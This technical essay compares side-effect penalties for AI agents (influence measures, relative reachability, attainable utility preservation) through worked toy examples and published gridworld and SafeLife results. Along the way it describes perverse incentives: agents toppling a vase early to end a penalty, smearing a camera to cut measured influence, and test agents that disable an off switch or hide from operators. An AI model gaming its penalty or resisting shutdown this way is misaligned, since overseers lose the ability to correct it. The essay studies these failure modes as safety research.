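The button example shows that the penalty can be far too small. Worse, the penalty can give the agent a reason to do harm. In Amodei and colleagues' other example, an agent penalized for empowerment might destroy a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

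The bench lets us calculate how strong this motive is. Suppose later penalties count as much as earlier ones and, as before, a toppled vase stays down. A careful robot never pushes, while a destructive one pushes at the first step and then continues its work. The totals below follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

| Total penalty over 20 steps, before multiplying by β | Careful robot | Robot that topples the vase at once |
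|---|---|---|
| State form (bits) | 16.2 | 0.811 |
| Action form (bits) | 8.3 | 2 |
| No-op form (total variation distance) | 0 | 1 |

Under the state form, the careful robot is penalized for 0.811 bits at each of the 20 steps, while the destructive robot is penalized for this amount only once. Toppling the vase therefore reduces the total penalty by 15.4β. Raising β to make the robot more cautious makes this reduction larger.

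Under the action form, each harmless action beside the standing vase adds a penalty of 0.415 bits, while pushing the vase over adds 2 bits. Five harmless actions add more than the push, so toppling the vase gives a lower total penalty whenever at least five steps remain. Discounting later penalties removes this incentive only if the discount is steep. In a task without end, toppling still gives the lower total as long as each step's penalty counts for more than about 79% of the previous step's. Turner and colleagues used 99.6% as the default in their experiments.

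The result also depends on irrelevant details of the controls. With the twelve extra gestures, the penalty is 4 bits for a push and only 0.093 bits for each harmless action. The careful robot's total penalty over 20 steps is then 1.9 bits, which is lower than the penalty for toppling the vase. In a job of 43 steps or more, however, toppling the vase again has the lower penalty.

Under the no-op form, leaving the vase alone incurs no penalty throughout the job, so the motive disappears. But this form also removes the protection that the bucket example called for. A robot that carries water into the room without spilling any receives no penalty, because it has changed nothing about the electronics. If its model predicts a 1% chance of a spill at some step, the penalty there is 0.01, but a danger missing from the model adds no penalty. The state form does penalize being near the electronics,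 whatever the robot expects to happen. However, the robot could end that penalty by pouring water over every computer as well as by leaving the room.

The same conflict arises with any penalty that recurs while an agent can affect an object and stops when it no longer can, whether or not the penalty uses logarithms or bits. Such a penalty favours destroying the object if the job is long enough and the agent has no other way to end its influence with a smaller total penalty. Being able to move out of reach does not always prevent this. On the bench with the fourth position, a robot that starts at the far end spends three steps within reach of the vase before it gets away, for a total penalty of 2.43 bits, compared with 0.811 for toppling the vase at once. The two penalties are equal only if the robot starts next to the fourth position.

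One fix would be to keep penalizing the robot for the vase after it has fallen, at the same rate as before. The penalty would then be 16.2 bits whatever the robot did, so it would have no reason to topple the vase, but also no reason to spare it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) agrees that minimizing empowerment directly can create perverse incentives, and suggests minimizing only its irreversible or "destructive" component. In the bench example, that component is the push. A penalty on the option to push would still give the robot a reason to topple the vase, because the option ends when the vase falls. Penalizing the push itself would remove that reason, but this is a penalty on effects rather than opportunities.

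### More precise sensors, more bits

The vase has only two states. For an object that can be anywhere along a line, such as a cup on a table, the number of bits depends on how finely one can tell its positions apart. Salge and colleagues give a formula for the case in which random noise blurs the outcome. If the agent's actions and the noise both follow bell curves, and the two simply add up, the mutual information is

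I = ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance).

The signal variance is the variance in the cup's position caused by the robot's actions. Suppose the actions shift the cup with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a camera locates the cup with a standard error of 1 cm. The ratio of variances is 100, so the influence is ½ log₂(1 + 100), or 3.33 bits. With a better camera, accurate to 1 mm, the ratio is 10,000 and the influence is 6.64 bits. The better camera roughly doubles the penalty, although the robot's possible effects on the cup are the same.

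A designer cannot correct for this by lowering β, because the vase scores 0.811 bits with either camera. Moving a cup on a table already scores higher than any possible influence on whether the vase is standing, and the better camera widens the gap. The logarithm also shrinks differences in scale that do matter. With the first camera, a robot that flings the cup with a standard deviation of 10 metres scores 9.97 bits, only three times the score of a robot that shifts it by 10 cm.

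The formula also implies a new way to evade the penalty. If the robot smears its camera lens until the error is 10 cm, its measured influence over the cup falls from 3.33 to 0.5 bits, even though the robot still moves the cup just as far.

The number of bits grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. Salge and colleagues point out that a simulation without randomness has no natural noise level, so someone has to choose one. Rounding positions into bins keeps the number finite but creates other errors. In their example, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and an observer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have two possible outcomes at 1.5 but only one at 1.0, even though the line is the same everywhere.

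In their simulations of a motor-driven pendulum, the assumed limit on the motor's power changed which positions had more empowerment. With a stronger motor, a new peak in empowerment appeared around the pendulum's lowest position. A penalty on empowerment could therefore steer an agent towards different states depending on the power limit an engineer assumes.

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, propose a way to avoid the infinity for robots whose motion is continuous and fully predictable. They first add a small amount of noise, the same in every state. Empowerment then splits into two terms, one for the spread of states the robot can reach and one for the noise. They drop the noise term because it is the same everywhere and so doesn't affect which states have the most empowerment. The remaining term is the logarithm of the volume of the region the robot can reach within a fixed time without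 a collision.

They use this as a reward, multiplying it by the ordinary reward for approaching a target. In 100 simulated layouts, a drone trained this way succeeded up to 99% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained without it, but took about a second longer to clear the obstacle. Greater empowerment made the drone safer here because a drone with more places to go has more ways to avoid a wall. A penalty on empowerment as a whole could therefore make the drone less safe. An influence penalty at least does not penalize the drone's control over its own position, as long as the designer does not list the drone among the irrelevant entities.

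Reversing the sign of this new measure does not give a usable penalty, however. The volume of places to which the robot can move an immovable object is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Subtracting that from the reward would give the robot an infinite reward for gluing the cup to the table. The penalty also depends on the units. If the robot can slide the cup anywhere along half a metre, the base-2 logarithm is −1 in metres, which would be a bonus, and 5.64 in centimetres, which would be a penalty. Dropping the noise term is harmless when the measure is only used to rank states by empowerment, but a penalty depends on the actual number.

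### Losses, gains and replacements

The robot gets the same score for setting a vase upright as for knocking it down, because mutual information depends on how reliably actions and outcomes go together, whatever the outcomes are. Suppose that in the bench example the vase starts on its side and the push rights it. Swapping the labels "standing" and "toppled" changes none of the probabilities, so the state form still gives 0.811 bits, the action form 2 bits for the push, and the no-op form 1 bit.

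*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates what could happen when a penalty measures the size of an effect but not its harm. An AI system controls a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to its output. Several reactions yield the product, each with different waste. To protect the surroundings, the designer subtracts a penalty for the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. The system then looks for a reaction with high output and little waste, even though that waste may be mostly toxic and another reaction may release a larger mass of something harmless, such as oxygen.

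Adjusting the weight of the penalty does not solve this. With a high weight the plant shuts down, and with a low one it may release poison. The penalty would also discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide if it found a way to do so at no cost. The penalty in this example measures mass instead of information, but an influence penalty would have the same weakness because it also measures the size of a change and not its value.

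Penalizing only a loss of empowerment would discourage the robot from toppling the vase, which takes it from 2.58 bits to 1.58, and would give it no motive to destroy things, but the penalty can miss harm that comes with an equal gain. Krakovna and colleagues identified this gap using a toy restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the agent takes the sushi off and puts a vase in its place, the vase will break at the end of the belt. The agent has lost the states with an intact vase but gained others with the sushi, so its empowerment may be the same as before. A loss of six reachable states and a gain of six others cancel out, whatever the states contain. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* repeats the objection.

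A more promising variant measures somebody else's empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant in small grid worlds where boxes can block the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which they estimated from actual behaviour instead of taking the maximum. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it was under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the worlds.

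Under this measure, a fall in bits is at least a loss to someone, whereas a fall in the agent's own influence may not be. But the number of bits lost still does not measure how serious the loss is. A person who can no longer choose between two chairs has lost 1 bit, and so has a person who can no longer choose between staying in a burning building and leaving it.

### Weighting objects by value

The obvious reply is that nobody has to treat all objects alike. A designer could give each entity a weight wⱼ according to its value, so that the state form becomes

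r(s, a) − β · Σ wⱼ · Cⱼ(s), summed over the task-irrelevant entities j.

Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest that relative reachability should weight each state the agent might no longer be able to reach. They observe that people value access to some states much more than to others, and propose learning the weights from human feedback.

Weights fix some of the examples. A designer can give the electricity grid a million times the weight of the pen. If each waste product in the chemical plant is a separate entity, the designer can give oxygen a weight of zero and the poisons a high weight. Weights also take less work than a list of forbidden acts, because the designer needs one number for the vase instead of separate rules for dropping it, pushing it and knocking it with an elbow.

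But under the state form, weighting objects by value strengthens the incentive to destroy them early. If a valuable vase has a weight of 100, the penalty over 20 steps is 1,623β for the careful robot and 81β for the robot that topples the vase. Toppling it reduces the penalty by about 1,540β, compared with 15.4β without the weight. The same happens under the action form wherever destruction already had the lower penalty. Only the no-op form works as the designer intended, with a penalty of 100β for breaking the vase and none for leaving it alone.

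A single weight also cannot separate good changes from bad ones in the same object. Carbon dioxide in the air is one object, so a positive weight discourages the plant from either adding or removing it, and a negative weight would reward the plant for emitting more. To distinguish the two changes, the designer has to assign values to the object's states instead of to the object as a whole.

Suppose, then, that a function vⱼ gives the value of each state of entity j. The natural penalty for an action is the expected loss of value compared with doing nothing:

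penalty = Σ max(0, E[vⱼ(Sⱼ′) | s, no-op] − E[vⱼ(Sⱼ′) | s, a]), summed over the task-irrelevant entities j.

Here E stands for the average over possible outcomes. This penalty applies to releasing carbon dioxide but not to capturing it, and it can count a blackout as a million times worse than a misplaced pen. It keeps the causal comparison with the no-op but no longer measures information. The rest of the penalty depends on values, which somebody has to supply for every object the agent might affect. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who tries to specify values over the whole range of possible states is again likely to specify the reward wrongly, and they conclude that how to specify the value of side effects "is still an open problem".

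## Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation compared with influence

Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) spare the designer most of the work of assigning values to objects by measuring how much the agent could still bring about after its action. If nobody can set a toppled vase upright, toppling it rules out every future in which it stands, whereas a chair the robot has moved can be put back.

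### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues split a side-effect penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. The baseline s′ is the state they compare with the actual state s, and the deviation measure d turns the difference into a number. The penalty for the action at step t is then

d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began work. Using it can penalize the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The clock's hands would have moved in that case too, so their movement doesn't add to the penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state the environment would be in if the agent had acted as it did up to the last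 step and then taken the no-op.

Suppose the robot at the bench topples the vase at step 5 of its 20 steps. The vase is still standing in the starting-state and inaction baselines, so under either one the robot receives a penalty at all 16 steps from step 5 on. Under the stepwise baseline it receives a penalty only once, because from step 6 on the vase would be down even if the robot did nothing.

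Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes the world was already in order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes people and natural processes would put it in order if the agent left them alone, and the stepwise baseline assumes people keep adjusting to what the agent does. The two older baselines can also create bad incentives. The starting-state baseline can lead an agent to take a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt, and the inaction baseline can lead it to put a rescued vase back on one.

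The no-op form of the influence penalty fits this scheme. Its baseline is stepwise inaction, and its deviation measure is the total variation distance between two distributions for a single object. The action form replaces the no-op with a mixture of all available actions. The state form has no baseline because it doesn't depend on what the agent did.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

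Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over all policies. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γ = 1, distance no longer matters, and reachability is simply the highest probability with which the agent could ever get there.

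The simplest deviation measure built on this is unreachability, the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Toppling the vase makes the baseline impossible to reach, so the unreachability is 1. That is also the maximum, so an agent that smashes a hundred vases in one blow pays no more than an agent that smashes one. RR looks at all the states in the environment instead of only the baseline:

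d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x in S

Here |S| is the number of states. Toppling the vase at the bench makes three of the six states unreachable, so with γ = 1 the RR penalty is 3/6, or 0.5. Moving along the bench has no penalty, because the robot can always move back.

With γ = 0.9, every change of position affects the penalty slightly. A robot that moves from the middle to the left end receives a penalty of 0.06 because it is further from the other positions. If it topples the vase from the middle, the penalty is 0.467.

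The RR penalty grows with the amount of damage, but each additional vase adds less to it. If the bench holds several vases that the robot can topple separately, each one it topples halves the number of reachable states. Compared with a robot that did nothing, the penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for toppling the tenth vase is only about 0.001. The no-op form does better on this point because it gives a penalty of 1 for every vase, however many are already down.

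### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues start by observing that designers correct their mistakes. If a factory robot has the wrong reward, its designers can replace the reward, but the new one won't help much if the robot has already destroyed the equipment. The robot should therefore remain able to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has told it what that goal is yet. AUP approximates this by having the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which need not include the correct one.

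Each of these auxiliary goals has its own reward function Rᵢ. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the largest discounted total of that reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty compares the action with the no-op:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|, summed over the auxiliary goals i

The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale, usually the sum of all the values Qᵢ(s, no-op). They multiply the result by a weight λ, which has the same role as β, and subtract the product from the task reward.

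Krakovna and colleagues write the same idea as a deviation between two states. If Vᵢ(s) is the most the agent could earn for goal i starting from s, then for N goals

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|.

In this example, there is a door at one end of the bench, and the robot has two auxiliary goals. One earns 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact, and the other earns 1 point for every step on which the robot is at the door. With a discount of 0.9, an intact vase is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points, and a toppled one is worth 0, so toppling the vase changes the value of the first goal by 10. It changes the value of the second by 0, because the robot can reach the door just as soon. The deviation is the average of the two changes, (10 + 0)/2, or 5.

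The result depends on the goals. If the only goal concerned the door, toppling the vase would incur no penalty. Adding a goal that rewards a toppled vase adds only a small penalty, because a robot that has just pushed the vase can earn 10 points, and one that has not can still earn 9 by pushing it on the next step.

Surprisingly, goals chosen at random can be enough, and the bench example suggests why. Suppose each goal assigns a random number of points to each of the six states. By symmetry, half of all such goals give the most points to a state in which the vase is standing, and toppling the vase makes that state permanently unreachable. The chance that none of five random goals is of this kind is 1 in 32.

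RR and AUP have a common form, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over sources of value, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty. In RR, the sources are states, and the value of each state is its reachability. In AUP, the sources are auxiliary goals. A penalty on the expected loss of value in each object has much the same form, but it uses the values that objects have now, whereas RR and AUP use what the agent could achieve later. None of the influence forms fits the pattern, because a total variation distance or a number of bits measures only the difference between two distributions.

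### Losses only, or every change

RR penalizes only losses, with f(d) = max(d, 0), whereas AUP also penalizes gains, with f(d) = |d|. Turner and colleagues justify penalizing an agent for becoming more capable with the example of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. In the baseline, the agent is off and can achieve nothing, so an agent that hides from its operators only gains abilities by comparison, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

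Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small environment made of squares, where the agent could disable an off switch before reaching its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, whether the penalty used reachability or attainable utility. Agents penalized for all changes left it alone. The no-op form would also protect the switch, since a disabled switch differs from a working one, but only if the designer had listed the switch as a task-irrelevant entity.

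Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes. At the bench, a robot that steps from the middle to the door raises the value of the door goal from 9 to 10 and receives a penalty of 0.5, although nobody has lost anything. Researchers still differ on whether to penalize gains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative effects.

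### A box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested the deviation measures on a gridworld in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. The agent can push the box back, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the starting state exactly. Both paths are irreversible, so both have an unreachability of 1. Relative reachability gives a higher value for the corner path, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere.

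They trained agents by tabular Q-learning, which stores a table of value estimates, one for each pair of state and action. An agent gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds for each penalty. To set β, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance over the last 100 episodes.

On a scale where 0 means pushing the box into the corner and 1 means taking the safe path, RR and attainable utility scored close to 1 under all three baselines. Unreachability scored 0 under all three, as did an agent with no penalty. The score measured performance on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. Choosing β by this score shows each penalty at its best, and a designer without access to such a score might not do as well. It also makes the failure of unreachability more convincing,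 since none of the eight weights raised its score above 0.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* repeated the contrast in 2020. An agent with an extra reward for being able to return to its starting state pushed the box into the corner, while one rewarded for being able to carry out possible future tasks pushed it to the right. With a baseline policy and in a deterministic environment, the future-task reward creates the same incentives as RR, so the result is further evidence for the same idea.

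### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues ran their experiments in five gridworlds, each with one tempting or avoidable side effect. The agent could push a crate into a corner in Options, bump into a pacing person in Damage, and disable an off switch in Correction. The other two gridworlds tested for bad incentives that a penalty might create. In Offset, the agent might put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and in Interference, it might stop a pallet on its way to a person.

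Completing the task earned 1 point, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for the side effect. The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes and trained for 2,000 more, with a discount of 0.996 and λ = 0.67. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time.

| Best outcome reached? | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
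|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The version of AUP in the top row planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A simpler version, which learned from experience without a model, disabled the off switch in Correction. In Options, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Above λ = 1, the agents never finished a task that ended the episode, because ending the episode wipes out every auxiliary goal at once, which makes the penalty exceed the reward.

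AUP did better than RR in the table, but the two differed in more than what they measured. RR also used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Those choices account for its two failures, since AUP failed Offset when it used the same baseline and failed Correction when it penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected RR to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* states that it would, although neither reports the experiment. These results are therefore better evidence about baselines and about penalizing gains than about whether to measure reachability or attainable utility.

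### From dozens of states to billions

The gridworlds had a few dozen states each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and said that both RR and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creates or destroys cells, and can disturb a pattern just by coming close.

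*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to this setting, using a single auxiliary goal. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and usually 3.9 million more learning its real task with the AUP penalty.

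Green cells were irrelevant to the task, so Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli measured side effects by how much the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects under AUP, relative to PPO | Task reward under AUP, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
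| Build grey cells, easy version | 27.8% | higher |
| Build grey cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its initial value, protected green cells better than AUP did when more of them were nearby and when the task was to remove red cells. Little changed on its own in those tasks, so the agent had probably caused any difference from the start. But agents with the cruder penalty earned less reward, and where yellow cells appeared at random, they usually earned none and wandered around.

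The cruder penalty charges the same for moving a crate as for destroying something. AUP charges little for changes the agent can easily undo, and Turner and colleagues prove a bound that explains this. Suppose an agent can get from one state to another, and back, in at most k steps each way. For any reward between 0 and 1 per step, the values of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

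With γ = 0.9, a change the robot can undo in one step alters the value of a goal by at most 1, whereas an irreversible change can alter it by up to 10. Stepping away from the door alters the value of a goal by 1, and toppling the vase alters the value of a goal by 10.

The SafeLife figures warrant caution. The agents were tested in the same environments in which they had trained, and the results varied with the set of environments. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the easy building task, where side effects fell the most. To their surprise, using four or eight auxiliary goals did not help as extra goals had in the gridworlds. Raising λ too far made the agent stop moving.

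### Five penalties on one bench

We compare RR and AUP with the three influence forms using variations on the bench. The values follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

In the first column, the robot topples the vase. In the second, a push slides the vase to another spot on the bench without toppling it, and another push slides it back. In the third, the robot stays still beside a standing vase that it could topple. In the last, a button replaces the vase. Pushing the button permanently cuts the power to a million houses, which the state records as a single entity, the grid. RR has no discounting, and AUP's auxiliary goals are for the object to be undamaged and for the robot to be at the door.

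| Charge for one step | Toppling the vase | Sliding the vase | Staying beside the vase | Cutting the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUP deviation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| State form (bits) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Action form (bits) | 2 | 2 | 0.415 | 2 |
| No-op form (total variation distance) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The units differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Sliding the vase shows the main advantage of RR and AUP. Influence on an object is the same whether or not the agent can undo the change, so all three influence forms penalize sliding the vase as much as toppling it. RR does not penalize a change that the robot can reverse. AUP also gives no penalty with these goals, and the penalty would be only 0.5 if the designer replaced the goal of an undamaged vase with a goal of keeping it in its original place.

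The same property makes the RR penalty depend on the robot's skill. If a better arm allowed the robot to set a toppled vase upright, the RR penalty for toppling it would fall from 0.5 to 0, while the penalty under the no-op form would stay at 1. A designer may welcome the lower penalty, but the robot would then receive no penalty for toppling a vase and leaving it on its side.

For a robot that stays beside the vase, RR and AUP give a penalty of zero, as the no-op form does. Like that form, they would not keep the water bucket away from the electronics unless the agent foresaw a spill. They do avoid the state form's incentive to topple the vase early. Under RR, a robot that leaves the vase standing for all 20 steps receives no penalty. One that topples it at the first step receives a total penalty of 0.5 under the stepwise baseline, or 10 under the inaction baseline, which repeats the penalty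 at every step. The inaction baseline creates a reason to delay, since toppling the vase at the last step adds a penalty of only 0.5.

None of the penalties in the table handles the power button, because each is the same for the grid as for the vase. AUP can do better if the designer supplies more goals. With one goal for the vase and one for the power supply of each house, the penalty for the power cut would be about a million times the penalty for the toppled vase, much as it would be under an influence penalty with a separate entity for each house. RR can improve less, because its penalty can never exceed 1. Suppose the state also records ten lamps, and the robot can light any combination of them while the power is on. Cutting the power would then eliminate 1,024 of the 1,025 possible combinations of power and lamps, for a penalty of 0.999, which is still only twice the penalty for the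 vase.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the futures AUP and the future-task method protect are "the agent's own options". Under these methods, a family's loss of heating would matter only insofar as it reduced what the agent could achieve. The influence score is also about the agent's abilities, but its no-op form measures the change in the object, whether or not the object is useful to the agent.

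Comparing distributions also helps when outcomes depend on chance. The vase on the shaky shelf falls half the time whatever the robot does. If the designer simulates the no-op separately, a quarter of the time the real vase will fall while the simulated one stays up, and RR will then penalize the robot 0.5 for bad luck. Lindner and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, in which the environment is so chaotic that any movement leads to a different state. They suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular histories, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. In 2021 they knew of no method that did so. The no-op form does this for one object and one step, and gives a penalty of zero for the shaky shelf. AUP as Turner and colleagues define it also avoids the problem here, because its Q-values are averages over possible outcomes.

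### What a designer has to supply

Relative reachability requires a set of states and the reachability of each state from every other, which makes 36 pairs at the bench. An environment with a billion states has a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not practical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states. They also used a simulator to compute the baselines.

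Computing requirements grow quickly with the future-task method. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact version ran out of memory. An approximate version with a neural network did run, but its agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without a penalty.

AUP needs one Q-function for each auxiliary goal, so the computation it requires depends on the number of goals and how hard they are to learn. In SafeLife, a training run on a graphics processor took 8 hours with AUP and 6 with PPO. The designer also has to choose the goals and λ. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) criticize the original method for offering no principled way to set λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They propose adjusting the weight automatically as losses occur.

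An influence penalty requires a list of entities, a decision about which of them are irrelevant to the task, and a model of what each action does to each entity in one step. It doesn't require estimating which states the agent could reach in the distant future or how well the agent could pursue any goal. It is therefore the simplest of the three penalties to compute when the objects are already known, and in the bench example it takes four predictions about one vase.

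However, needing a list of objects is a disadvantage. Krakovna and colleagues think methods that rely on predefined features of the state are promising but not general, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* adds that such features increase the burden on the designer. RR needs no list. In the Box world, nobody had to tell the agent that the box mattered, because pushing it into a corner reduced the number of reachable states.

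### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines, AUP and the no-op form all assume that doing nothing is a sensible standard of comparison. This assumption fails for a moving car, as it does for the robot carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Comparing with inaction from the start of the episode doesn't necessarily help, because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the car is already moving in the starting state if the agent takes over from a human driver.

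AUP penalizes the agent for keeping the car on the road, which is worse than missing a penalty. Under the no-op the car crashes, and a crashed car can achieve very few auxiliary goals. Staying on the road therefore makes a large difference, and AUP penalizes every large difference. Penalizing only losses avoids this problem, since the agent loses nothing by not crashing, but the agent still spills the coffee without penalty.

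*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* replies that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe. A bad default outcome is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. This argument is reasonable for a cleaning robot that fails to catch a vase someone else has dropped, but much less convincing for a driver who lets go of the wheel. It also does not address the coffee example, since the coffee would still count as spilled by default.

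The objection applies differently to the influence forms. Suppose the car is one step from a sharp bend, and the agent has ten equally likely steering commands. Nine, including the no-op, crash the car and spill the coffee, a task-irrelevant entity. The no-op form assigns a penalty of 1 to the command that keeps the coffee in its cup and 0 to the nine that spill it.

The action form doesn't use a no-op but gives a similar result here. The average outcome is mostly spilled coffee, so the penalty is 3.32 bits for keeping the coffee in the cup and only 0.15 bits for spilling it. The state form penalizes every command by 0.469 bits, so this objection doesn't apply to it. It still has its earlier fault, because the penalty for the coffee ends once the coffee is on the floor.

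With a one-step horizon, the no-op form works most of the time. On a straight road, letting go of the wheel for a tenth of a second has no effect on the coffee, so the agent is correctly penalized for spilling it. The form fails only when a crash is one step away. RR and AUP usually follow the no-op further into the future to catch delayed effects, and on a winding road those imagined futures nearly always end in a crash.

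As with the box, a designer could choose a safer reference action. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but note that this kind of baseline is hard to define without referring to the task. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the rate of harm relative to a reference action that the designer either fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, which uses the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human as the standard.

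At the sharp bend, the no-op form could use the one safe steering command as its reference, but someone has to know which command is safe at every bend. Lindner and colleagues call designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem, and say impact penalties cannot be used for such tasks until someone solves it.

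## Which objects are irrelevant, and what if the task requires touching them

An influence penalty applies only to task-irrelevant entities, so someone has to decide which entities those are. This is easy for the omelette, because the task requires broken eggs. The eggs are therefore relevant, and the robot may crack them without a penalty. Relative reachability makes no such exception and penalizes the loss of every state with whole eggs. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, object that penalties of this kind apply to all irreversible effects, even those people want.

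Many tasks are harder than the omelette, because they require the agent to disturb something without requiring it to disturb any particular thing.

### Three jars and a vase

Suppose a robot has to fetch a bag of flour from the back of a shelf. Three jars block the way on one side and a vase blocks it on the other. The robot can move the jars unharmed onto a table, one per time step, or reach through the other side and break the vase. Both plans earn the same task reward.

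The robot can reach the flour by breaking only the vase or by moving only the jars, so the task doesn't require changing any particular one of these four objects. All four are therefore task-irrelevant entities under the definition, even though the robot must change at least one of them to reach the flour.

These penalties are calculated from the definitions. Under the no-op form, the penalty for lifting a jar is 1, because lifting it is certain to change its position and doing nothing is certain to leave it in place. Lifting three jars therefore adds a penalty of 3, while breaking the vase adds only 1. If the task reward is R, the jar plan earns R − 3β and the vase plan earns R − β, so the robot prefers to break the vase at every positive β, and the preference grows with β.

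Relative reachability without discounting gets this case right. Moving the jars has a penalty of 0 because the robot can put them back, while breaking the vase has a penalty of 0.5, as on the bench, so the robot moves the jars at every positive β.

The no-op form does even worse if the robot is slow. If carrying each jar takes ten time steps, the jar's position differs from the no-op outcome at every step, and the total penalty for the three jars is 30. Weighting objects by value can protect the vase on this shelf, but a weight of 3.5 is too low if someone adds a fourth jar.

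### What the weight can repair

The weight β multiplies every plan's penalty by the same number, so it can't change which plan has the larger penalty. Raising β helps when the plan the designer wants has the smaller penalty, as when a robot walks round a vase, but does harm in the shelf example, where that plan has the larger penalty.

Suppose the vase plan earns 1 point less than the jar plan because the robot has to walk to the other side of the shelf. The robot now moves the jars only if β is below 0.5. The same robot also works in a hallway, where it loses 2 points of task reward by sparing another vase. There it spares the vase only if β is above 2, so no single value of β is right for both places.

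In the chemical plant described by Lindner and colleagues, the penalty can be lower for the poisonous reaction than for the harmless one, so again no penalty weight makes the plant both safe and useful.

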